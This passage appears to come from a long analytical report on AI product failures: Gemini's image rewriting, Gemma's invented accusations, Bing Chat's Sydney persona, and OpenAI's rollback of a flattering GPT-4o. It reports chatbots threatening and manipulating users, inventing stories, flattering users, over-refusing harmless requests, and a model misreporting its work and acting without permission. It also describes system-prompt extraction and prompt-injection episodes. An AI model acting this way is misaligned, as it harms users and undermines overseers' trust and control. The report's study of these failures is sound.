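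In February 2023, Meta tried to restrict access to its next model, Llama, from the start by requiring researchers to apply through a form. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, attributed the form to the abuse the company had received over Galactica. A week later, someone posted a download link for the weights on 4chan.

### Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024, Google began letting users of its Gemini app create pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures the app had made of racially diverse Nazis, and it seemed to refuse all requests for pictures of white men. On February 22, Google turned off the generation of pictures of people and left the rest of the app running.

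Google published an explanation the next day. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, wrote that Google had tuned the feature, which ran on the image model Imagen 2, to show a range of people when users asked for football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan did not say what caused the second fault or what the tuning consisted of.

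Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* reported that Gemini rewrote users' requests to add diversity before it made the pictures. Some users exposed the added words by ending a request with "with a sign that says", which made those words appear on a sign in the picture. On this account, the image model drew more or less what the rewritten request described. Raghavan's version may also be true, since Google could have tuned the chatbot to rewrite requests.

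Google could presumably have turned off the prompt rewriting overnight, but that would have exposed the bias it was meant to hide. Image models learn from pictures in which some groups are scarce or stereotyped. According to Platformer, an early version of Midjourney, a rival image generator, responded to the word "woman" with much the same pouting white face each time. The added words were only a surface fix for this bias, and Google withdrew the feature because they misfired. A better version would have to add variety to "a football player" but not to "a German soldier in 1935". Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that Google's staff had probably lacked the resources and time to do it.

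Google's executives described the failure differently. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the diversity feature well-intended but applied "too bluntly", as Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back 'in a few weeks'* (2024) reports. Google cofounder Sergey Brin mostly blamed a lack of thorough testing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'*. In a staff memo covered by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai promised better launch procedures, stronger evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Brin's explanation is easy to believe, since a few dozen requests for historical scenes would have revealed the problem. But it explains only why Google launched the feature with the fault, not how the fault arose.

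Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024) reported Hassabis's estimate of when the feature would return, but it didn't return until the end of August. Google's *New in Gemini* announced a new image model, Imagen 3, along with improved test sets, red-teaming exercises and "clear product principles". At first, only paying subscribers could generate pictures of people, and only in English. Google also excluded photorealistic images of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Those exclusions have little to do with the historical errors, and Raghavan had said the first version was already tuned to avoid violence and depictions of real people.

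The announcement does not mention rewriting. Google changed the model, the testing and the audience at once, so outsiders cannot tell which change caused any improvement. A fault is also less likely to surface with a small audience, so the quiet first weeks after the relaunch were poor evidence that Google had fixed it.

### Gemma

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models for developers to download and adapt. It also offered Gemma in AI Studio, a website where developers can try models by typing to them. At a Senate hearing on October 29, 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, confronted a Google representative about Gemma's false claims that the activist Robby Starbuck had been accused of child rape and that she had defended him. The next day, she complained in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Blackburn, 2025). When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been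 accused of rape?", Gemma had also produced a false accusation against her, with links to fake news articles.

Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, reports that Google announced the removal hours after a Republican senator published a letter of complaint, and that it was vague about the reason. According to Android Authority's summary in *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), Google's position was that it had never meant Gemma for factual questions from consumers. Developers could still use the model through the API.

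According to *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, Google replied in writing that such fabrications were unavoidable in all language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was sufficient mitigation. Blackburn rejected both claims. She wrote that people had downloaded Gemma more than 200 million times and that developers had built the same weights into hundreds of applications, so the model "has not been contained".

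She was right about containment. AI Studio was probably where a layperson could most easily mistake Gemma for a reference work, so removing it from there did some good. But a consumer may use the model through someone else's app without seeing its name, and Google can't switch that app off. Even if Google retrained Gemma and published a corrected version, whoever runs the old copy would decide whether to replace it.

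Blackburn also argued that Google's flagship model, Gemini, proved the fault was avoidable because it did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. This shows that Google could prevent this particular answer in another product, but one question is little evidence of how often Gemini invents things about other people. Gemini may also avoid the answer because of its size, web search or a filter, which a small downloadable model would not necessarily have. Blackburn also saw a pattern of bias against conservatives. Testing that would require asking Gemma the same question about many politicians from both parties.

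Gemma returned to AI Studio on April 2, 2026, when Google released Gemma 4 and made its two larger versions available there, The Next Web (2026) reported. Gemma 4 had new weights, but Google has not linked them to a fix for the earlier error. It had attributed that error to hallucination, which describes the type of error but does not explain why the model made it. By the time of the release, total Gemma downloads had passed 400 million and developers had made more than 100,000 variants, according to Google's *Gemma 4*.

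### Whether early withdrawal discards evidence

Some researchers objected when Galactica was taken offline. Bouchard argued that "we need it online to test its limitations" and that researchers should be free to publish imperfect work. Taylor's team had wanted the demo for a similar reason. The team was small and hoped to catch up with OpenAI, so it needed to learn quickly what people would ask a science model. Their questions would also have been useful for post-training.

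Meta had acted on this argument three months earlier. In August 2022 it released a public demo of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot for casual conversation. The chatbot made what Vice describes as "offensive and untrue" statements, but Meta left it online. Pineau acknowledged at the time that some of the replies were painful to see, but said public demos were necessary for building robust conversational systems. Her later reason for withdrawing Galactica, that people might be misled into using it, applies less to a chatbot made for small talk.

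ScatterLab's figures show what a large public can contribute. Suppose that one user in 2,000 sets off some fault. A pilot with 2,000 people misses it with probability

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{2000} \approx 0.37$$

while 820,000 users set it off about 410 times. For rare faults there is no cheap substitute for numbers, unless the developer hires people to provoke the system deliberately. ScatterLab's pilot users apparently did little of that, and many of the later ones did a lot.

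Finding common faults doesn't require a large number of users. Gemini's historical errors and Galactica's invented papers appeared in almost everyone's first few attempts, so a handful of testers would have found them in an afternoon without misleading anybody. The public is also an unrepresentative sample of intended users. Taylor complained that journalists asked Galactica about topics outside its domain, which made their questions a poor guide to what scientists would ask. He added that his team "should have known better".

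Withdrawing a chatbot or demo stops new evidence from public use, but the developer can keep its logs and go on testing the same weights in private. ScatterLab lost evidence because it erased the databases behind Luda, presumably including the one needed to trace each offensive reply to its source. It erased them because of the privacy violations, which would have continued if the bot had stayed online.

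Withdrawing a system hinders outside researchers more than its developer, because they may no longer be able to run it. Anyone with enough hardware can still download Galactica and test Taylor's explanation of its false citations by setting the temperature close to zero. But nobody outside Google can run the Gemini image feature of February 2024 to find out how much the prompt rewriting contributed to its problems.

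## Bing Chat's Sydney persona and Microsoft's limits on conversation length

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023. The chatbot ran on a language model from OpenAI and could search the web before answering. Microsoft admitted people gradually from a waiting list, which more than a million joined in the first 48 hours, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits* (2023). Within days, some early testers were posting conversations in which Bing threatened them, argued with them about the date or professed love. Microsoft had suspended Tay within a day, but it kept Bing Chat running and limited each conversation to five questions.

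### What testers saw

*Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes several of the best-known conversations. One user asked for showtimes for *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had come out in December 2022. Bing replied that the film was not showing yet because it was February 2022. When the user pointed out the mistake, Bing insisted that it was right and threatened to end the conversation unless the user apologized.

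New York Times reporter Kevin Roose talked to Bing about psychology and asked about its inner desires. Bing wrote that it loved him, and that he and his wife did not love each other. When a Verge reporter asked for gossip about Microsoft, Bing claimed to have operated its developers' webcams without their knowledge. The model could only search the web and write text, so it had made the story up.

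Other threats concerned the chatbot's own instructions. Marvin von Hagen had posted on Twitter a set of rules that the chatbot had revealed, which gave its name as Sydney, an old code name according to Microsoft. Bing later found his tweets in a web search. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected its replies, along with about ten other examples, in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). Bing called von Hagen a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and told him "My rules are more important than not harming you". It also warned a user who had tried to extract the rules that it could expose personal information and ruin the user's chances of a job or degree.

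Hubinger could not be certain every example was real, but he included only those with screenshots and thought their shared quirks, such as heavy repetition, would be hard for a person to fake. Nobody outside Microsoft could tell how common such replies were. The company reported that 71% of testers had given the chatbot's answers a thumbs up in the first week, but general approval is a poor measure of rare hostile replies.

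### Complaints from India in 2022

Microsoft tested the chatbot in India and Indonesia before the launch. On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney that had written "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). When Gupta asked how to give feedback, the chatbot answered, "I do not learn or change from your feedback. I am perfect and superior," according to The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023). Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, found all the same misbehavior in this thread as in the February conversations, including a fixation on a fictional battle between Sydney's creator and a rival AI called Sophia.

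Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, tweeted after the launch that the hostility was "a genuine surprise". He wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Gupta's complaint contradicts him, as does The Star's report that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive responses dating back to November.

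The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses before the launch, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. At least one member of the public had described the fault in detail eleven weeks before Microsoft launched Bing Chat.

### Caps, refusals and styles

Microsoft first addressed the behavior on February 15 in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, which acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or give responses outside "our designed tone". Microsoft said this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. It added that such a response took a lot of prompting to get, so most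 people would not run into it.

Two days later it imposed the cap. A turn is one question and one reply.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| February 24 | 6 or 8 | 100 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| By March 31 | 20 | 200 |

The session cap for late February is uncertain because Parakhin mentioned in March that it had slipped back from eight to six by mistake.

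The first cap was stricter than Microsoft's figures suggested. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* noted that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, but the cap was five turns. Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, quotes a spokesperson saying that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. The other 10% would all have run into the limit, even if Microsoft counted the chatbot's replies as messages. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) described the limited chatbot as useless for coding or formatting text, tasks that usually take several rounds of correction.

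When Microsoft introduced the cap, Bing also began answering "personal" questions with a canned reply that it preferred not to continue the conversation and was still learning. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* found that "Who is Sydney?", "What is Bing Chat?" and "How are you?" all triggered this refusal. Like Zo's refusals, it blocked some small talk as well as the targeted topic. Bing could also end a conversation by itself and ignore any further messages.

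Microsoft also announced a choice of conversation styles on February 21. "Precise" would give shorter answers focused on search, "Creative" would give longer and chattier ones, and "Balanced" would fall between them. A developer can produce such styles by varying the system prompt, the temperature or the model. The choice let users who liked a talkative chatbot have one without making it the default for people looking up simple facts.

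Microsoft was confident enough in these measures to expand access to the chatbot immediately. On February 22, five days after the cap, it was bringing the chatbot to phones, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023).

### How a turn cap acts on the context

The product's software sends the model the whole conversation again at each turn, so the context grows. Write $x_i$ for the user's message at turn $i$, $y_i$ for the reply, and $r_n$ for whatever the software has retrieved from the web by turn $n$. The context at that turn is then

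$$c_n = (r_n, x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}, y_{n-1})$$

and the model draws its next reply from $p(y \mid s, c_n, x_n)$. A cap of $N$ turns stops $n$ from exceeding $N$. The software then clears the context, and the next conversation starts from nothing.

Clearing the context removes the model's own earlier replies, which can otherwise lead it to repeat bad behavior. If the reply $y_3$ is a threat, then at turn 4 the model is continuing a conversation in which one speaker makes threats, so another threat is more probable.

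How much a session cap helps depends on how the risk of a hostile reply changes with conversation length. If every reply has the same 0.1% chance of being hostile, a user who sends 50 messages has a 4.9% chance of at least one hostile reply, whether in one session or ten sessions of five, so the cap doesn't reduce the risk. If the chance is instead 0.01% at the first turn of a session and rises by 0.01 percentage points with each later turn, one session of 50 turns gives a 12% chance of at least one hostile reply, while ten sessions of five give 1.5%.

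In both cases the cap leaves $p$ unchanged, and users can reach some of the bad contexts in fewer than five turns, for instance by pasting in a long text. Bing can also retrieve one, and a single news article may be longer than the five exchanges the cap allows.

### Hostility in short conversations

Microsoft's diagnosis fits Roose's conversation well because the conversation was long. Microsoft mentioned in its February 15 post that a few testers had chatted for two hours. OpenAI later acknowledged that long conversations can also weaken ChatGPT's safeguards.

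The diagnosis doesn't fit several other conversations well. The Avatar dispute began with a request for showtimes and turned hostile when the user corrected the date. Bing called another user its enemy for pointing out that it was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text from a user or a web page overrides the developer's instructions. In the comments on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, someone who had used Bing only about four times reported that it became defensive over an innocent question about ASCII art, pictures made from typed characters. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in a column republished by Communications of the ACM that Bing "went off the rails really fast".

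Mirroring the user's tone explains some of these cases. One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that most users in the screenshots wrote as if they wanted to upset somebody without being openly aggressive. Another replied that the same messages would not make ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude behave remotely like this. Both may be right, since the users' messages could have provoked Bing without explaining why it, unlike its rivals, responded with threats. Mirroring also explains the love declarations poorly, because Roose had told Bing that he was married and loved his wife.

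Screenshots can show that hostility did not require 15 questions, but they can't rule out an effect of conversation length, because people post the worst conversations and leave out the dull ones. Measuring that effect would require dividing the number of hostile replies at each turn by the number of conversations that reached that turn. Microsoft had the logs to do this, but neither of its February posts gave such figures.

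Something other than the cap had probably improved by the end of March, though the evidence is indirect. By then Microsoft allowed 20 turns per session, more than the 15 questions at which it had said the problem appeared. If long sessions were the cause and Microsoft had changed nothing else, the hostile replies should have returned. No comparable wave followed, and Digital Trends wrote that Bing Chat was in "a much better place" than in February. Microsoft could have improved the refusals, the system prompt or the weights. When it raised the limit on March 8, its marketing chief, Yusuf Mehdi, credited engineers' progress on quality but did not describe what they had done.

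### Why Bing behaved worse than ChatGPT

ChatGPT, also built on OpenAI's technology, had been public for more than two months when Bing Chat launched. ChatGPT made things up, but it rarely threatened anyone. Outsiders proposed several explanations for the difference between the two chatbots.

The writer Gwern Branwen suggested in the comments on Hubinger's post that Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4, then unreleased, which Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues. On this account, Microsoft had skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that uses people's judgments of answers as the reward signal and that OpenAI had used to make ChatGPT polite and cooperative. A model without RLHF is closer to a plain predictor of text, and the internet has plenty of escalating arguments. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, made a compatible guess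 in Cold Takes' *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk*, that Bing was probably acting out a kind of story it had seen before and had not developed goals of its own.

Branwen's evidence was circumstantial. Branwen noticed that Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering work on responsible AI, had described supervised learning from examples in a launch presentation on the chatbot's training, but did not seem to include anything like RLHF. Parakhin had tweeted that the chatbot ran on the best model OpenAI had produced so far. The Wall Street Journal's report also supported the theory, since OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft against rushing to integrate its technology without training it more.

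Another commenter had tested models through OpenAI's API for sycophancy. Some post-trained models agreed with whatever views the user expressed, but none of the base models did. If that pattern held for Bing, its readiness to quarrel would suggest little post-training. Branwen considered this evidence ambiguous, because Bing was polite enough until somebody started an argument, and training on dialogues full of bickering could also make a model argumentative.

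Microsoft confirmed part of the theory in mid-March. Fortune (2023) reported that Bing had used an early version of GPT-4 for the previous five weeks, which means since launch. Microsoft's announcement established only that the model was GPT-4, although Branwen then wrote that a GPT-4 without RLHF "has now been confirmed". The missing RLHF is a reasonable inference from Bird's talk and the reported warning. One commenter proposed instead that Microsoft had used RLHF to give Bing a different character from ChatGPT's and had chosen the character badly. Bing's replies alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

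Hubinger raised a more worrying possibility. Bing's model was newer and presumably larger than ChatGPT's, and *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which he coauthored, gave some evidence that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. A commenter who had studied the paper replied that it showed this only for models playing an "Assistant" character. Branwen answered that Sydney was such a character. The finished GPT-4 is better evidence. OpenAI released it in ChatGPT in March 2023, and it did not become known for threatening users, so size alone did not make the early version's problems impossible to fix.

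The system prompt that von Hagen and others extracted gave the chatbot a name and told it to keep its rules confidential. Some commenters thought this explained both its secretiveness and its aggression toward people who had tried to extract the rules. Bing called its prompt "confidential and permanent" even when the question had nothing to do with permanence, so its replies probably did repeat wording from the rules.

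Commenters disagreed about how much of the leaked text was real. Branwen pointed out that parts of it described abilities Bing could not have had, and that Parakhin had said the leaks omitted major parts of the prompt, the sample conversations. Another commenter had reproduced the rules many times and saw them change when Microsoft updated Bing, which suggests that they came from the prompt rather than from training. This commenter also got Bing to print one of the sample conversations by asking for it in an encoded form. The leaks were probably mostly genuine, but incomplete and partly invented.

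Even if the prompt was genuine, it would explain only part of Sydney's behavior. Dubiński and colleagues found that the same line in a system prompt can be harmless in one model and produce many harmful answers in another. Microsoft could have run a similar experiment by giving Sydney's rules to a model with ChatGPT's post-training, and giving Bing's model a plain prompt with no persona. If the first model had made threats and Bing's model had stopped, a prompt edit would have been the right fix.

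Bing could read what people wrote about it. It threatened von Hagen after finding his tweets. When a Reddit user asked it to read an article about extracting its hidden prompt, it responded defensively and denied that such attacks could work on it. After newspapers covered Sydney's threats, a search could add an account of a menacing AI called Sydney to the context of a model whose prompt gave it that name. Branwen called the injected search results a "wild card" that added to the effects of poor training.

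Retrieval explains how a conversation could turn hostile almost immediately, which Microsoft's diagnosis does not. But it cannot explain every case. No article about Bing was needed to start the Avatar dispute, and Gupta's complaint from India dates from November 2022, when hardly anyone had written about Sydney.

Several of these causes could have acted at once. The complaints from India are the best evidence about which mattered most, since Sydney behaved there much as it did later in the United States, but their meaning depends on which model the Indian users were talking to. Parakhin wrote that the first version had run on Turing-Megatron, a model built without OpenAI's involvement, and that Microsoft had then changed the system gradually. If the insults Gupta reported came from that model, an unfinished GPT-4 could not have caused them, and the more likely causes would be things the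 two versions shared, such as the persona or Microsoft's training dialogues.

Microsoft gave conflicting answers about whether its tests of Bing in India used GPT-4. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed they had. He had heard that Microsoft ran the tests without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, according to the NZ Herald's version of the article. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that Microsoft later confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

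The reversal removes the main objection to Branwen's theory, though it does not prove that Gupta in particular was talking to GPT-4. The best-supported explanation of why Bing was so much worse than ChatGPT is that it ran an early GPT-4 with too little post-training. The prompt and the retrieved pages probably account for much of what it was hostile about.

### Copilot in 2024 and later imitations of Sydney

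Microsoft renamed Bing Chat to Copilot in late 2023. In February 2024, users posted replies in which Copilot called itself SupremacyAGI and demanded worship. Many got these replies by pasting in a message that used this name and complained about having to worship it. Other users asked Copilot not to use emojis, saying they had a condition that made emojis dangerous to them. Copilot used them anyway, then taunted the users and wrote that it did not care whether they lived or died. Microsoft attributed the replies to prompts designed to get around its safety systems and said it had strengthened its filters, another surface fix.

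The SupremacyAGI message gave Copilot the role it went on to play, so it is weak evidence about how Copilot behaved with ordinary users. The emoji conversations are closer to Sydney, and may have escalated through the same loop as a long hostile session, only faster. Copilot used emojis habitually, and once it had written one, the text showed a speaker ignoring a vulnerable person's plea not to use them, which is likely to continue with cruelty. If so, the whole escalation happened within one answer, where a turn cap has no effect.

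Copilot's similar behavior in February 2024 may not have come from the original fault. Microsoft had had a year to replace or retrain the model, and it has not said how Copilot's weights were related to Bing's a year earlier. A new model could fail in the same way if its makers left the same weakness in its post-training. It could also have learned the persona from the many transcripts of Sydney on the web.

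Branwen had predicted the second possibility in February 2023, arguing that every article, tweet and screenshot about Sydney would end up in the training data of future models and make the persona easy for them to reproduce. About a year and a half later, Branwen wrote that people had reported Sydney-like personas in Copilot and in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and that both were "possibly downstream" of the Sydney conversations. Some of these personas brought up their own training unprompted or made manipulative threats.

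Claude 3 Opus is the more informative of the two because Anthropic trained it independently. Its weights don't derive from Bing's, so any resemblance to Sydney must have come from its training text or from users' prompting. Users who know about Sydney can steer a model toward it without meaning to, and reports of striking conversations don't show how often the persona appears. A developer could measure the influence of the text by training two small models on the same data, except with everything about Sydney removed for one of them, and comparing how each responds to an insult.

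*OpenAI #16*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, attributes Sydney's presence in the training data to the Indian tests. The public launch is a more likely source, because the tests left a few forum posts, while the launch produced worldwide news coverage and thousands of screenshots. Microsoft could limit conversations with its own chatbot to five turns, but it could not control this text or the companies that would train on it.

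## OpenAI's rollback of a flattering GPT-4o in 2025

In ChatGPT's best-known failure, it praised and agreed with almost anything users told it for a few days in April 2025, whereas Sydney had picked fights with its users. The problem began with an update to the model's weights. OpenAI first edited the system prompt, then began rolling back the update the next day. It later published far more about the cause than Microsoft had about Sydney.

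### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing an updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described the changes to how it responded as "subtle" and said the updated model was better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes.

Users noticed more blatant flattery. In a Reddit post described by VentureBeat (2025), someone pitched a joke business selling literal "shit on a stick", and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. It praised the clarity and self-trust of another user, who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, it also reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might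 make important life decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but neither of OpenAI's two posts about the incident included an estimate of how many of them got such answers.

OpenAI watched the early usage data for two days, then changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began the rollback on Monday. It spread the rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

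In the leaked prompts that Willison compared, OpenAI first told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". In the new version, it told the model to engage warmly yet honestly and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". CL4R1T4S's *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (2025), an entry in a collection of leaked prompts, also includes the neighboring lines about follow-up questions and which tool to use for pictures, which OpenAI barely changed.

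Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced the edit, calling it an "antidote", and wrote that the original system message had unintended effects. Willison and others concluded that the line about vibes had caused the flattery. OpenAI later denied this, and other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt since long before the change. If so, the line can't explain the sudden change by itself, though it could still have made the new weights' behavior worse.

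OpenAI wrote that the prompt edit was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but gave no figure for its effect. It probably had the data to estimate one, because some users were talking to the flattering model under the new prompt between Sunday night and the end of the rollback. OpenAI could have compared their conversations with those from earlier on Sunday, though this would not have separated the effect of deleting the old line from the effect of adding the new one. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, said in a Reddit Q&A that system prompts can shape tone but are too blunt to make a model disagree gracefully, and that OpenAI was relying more on training for that.

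### How a reward for approval can favor flattery

OpenAI described its training process in the longer of its two posts, published on May 2. During reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it. Staff often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model.

The April update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher training data, that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check",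 and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as a model tailoring its answers to the quirks of the people who judge them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give either a candid answer or a flattering one. Two reward signals score each answer from 0 to 1:

| Signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
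|---|---|---|
| Primary reward, $R_1$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Reward from thumbs data, $R_2$ | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Training uses a weighted average of the two, where $w$ is the weight on the thumbs data:

$$R(y) = (1-w)\,R_1(y) + w\,R_2(y)$$

With $w = 0$ the candid answer wins by 0.3. With $w = 0.25$ it still wins, 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering answer wins once $w$ passes 0.375, and at $w = 0.5$ it leads 0.70 to 0.60.

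In the same example, two changes can together cause a fault that neither causes alone. Suppose the thumbs data is added with a weight $w$ of 0.25, and a second change makes the primary reward more lenient toward flattery, so that it scores the candid answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.6. The candid answer wins by 0.1 with either change alone but loses by 0.625 to 0.675 with both, so a team that tested the changes separately would have missed the fault.

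A loss of 0.05 sounds harmless, but training can turn it into a large change in behavior. Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $p_0$ is the starting model's probability for an answer and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best achievable result is

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often and $\beta = 0.02$. The flattering answer then has a probability of less than 1% with either change alone and 92% with both. OpenAI has not published its real rewards or weights, so the example shows only that its explanation could work.

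The evidence that it did work this way is thin. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated each change. Such an experiment might not have needed much new training. If the company had kept the models from its separate tests, it could have run a sycophancy test on each of them and on the combined model. (It did trace a later oddity, its models' habit of mentioning goblins, to a reward that favored creature words.)

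In its first post, on April 29, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models. Three days later, it described the reward based on this data as new in the update. Willison was surprised that a company with years of such data had only now used it this way. Both descriptions can be true if OpenAI had used the data less directly before. The company also reported that a user's stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they increased it broadly.

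On April 27, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates for the flattery. The update before the April one dated from March 27. If that version was already too flattering, a reward added in April can't have caused the whole problem, although it may well explain why it suddenly became obvious.

### Why the tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, where a small share of users gets the new model and the rest keep the old one, people seemed to like the update. But some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

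The offline evaluations included mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published specification for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but their work had not become part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether a malicious user could get the model to cause harm, not how the model treated ordinary users, such as someone asking for an opinion on a business plan.

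OpenAI had trouble measuring changes in GPT-4o's behavior even before the 2025 rollback. When it updated the model in August 2024, it wrote in its release notes that users tended to prefer the new version, but that it could not say exactly how the answers differed because measuring such differences was still a research problem.

The A/B test had a different weakness. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much people used the model. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, so it could expect good ratings whether the answers had become more helpful or merely more pleasing. The test also could not detect whether users who enjoyed the praise later regretted decisions it had encouraged.

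The testers had not been looking for sycophancy in particular, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, points out that such impressions could not block a launch the way tests for catastrophic risks could.

The AI newsletter Interconnects hesitates to say that OpenAI should have trusted its expert testers, because slightly strange models are common and it is hard to tell what, if anything, is wrong with one. The testers' unease about GPT-4o is famous because it turned out to be justified, but nobody outside the company knows how often testers felt uneasy about an update that then caused no trouble. Vague complaints are more useful when turned into measurements. For example, a tester can ask the model for its opinion of the same plan twice, presenting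 it once as their own and once as a rival's.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B results looked good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy before release, publish fuller release notes, and in some cases run an extra trial with volunteers.

Some evidence suggests that the promise about launches had an effect. In June 2025 the company rolled back an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. In September 2026 it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model was not always honest about what it had done and pressed ahead with tasks without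 asking permission. Deception, which had been on the list since May 2025, was one reason for the cancellation.

### What the rollback restored

OpenAI said that it had gone back to "the previous GPT‑4o version". Judging by its release notes, this was the March 27 version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, instead names the November 2024 version. That would mean OpenAI also undid its January and March updates, but the company did not mention doing so. If OpenAI restored the March version, the rollback removed only one of the two updates that Altman had complained about.

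After the rollback, a CNN reporter (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It first offered to explore the question philosophically, then said there was no evidence that any human is literally a deity. This is better than validating a delusion, but a single question is limited evidence of how the chatbot behaved after the rollback.

On May 8, Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities before he left the company, published *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* He argued that OpenAI had lacked the right tests, and he asked what sycophancy tests would have shown if the company had run them.

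When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it published its own sycophancy results in the model's system card, a document about safety testing. On an offline test where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The GPT-4o in these comparisons was presumably the restored version, since OpenAI had listed no new GPT-4o model after the April rollback. The figures don't measure how much the rollback helped, but they do show that the restored version left a lot of room for improvement.

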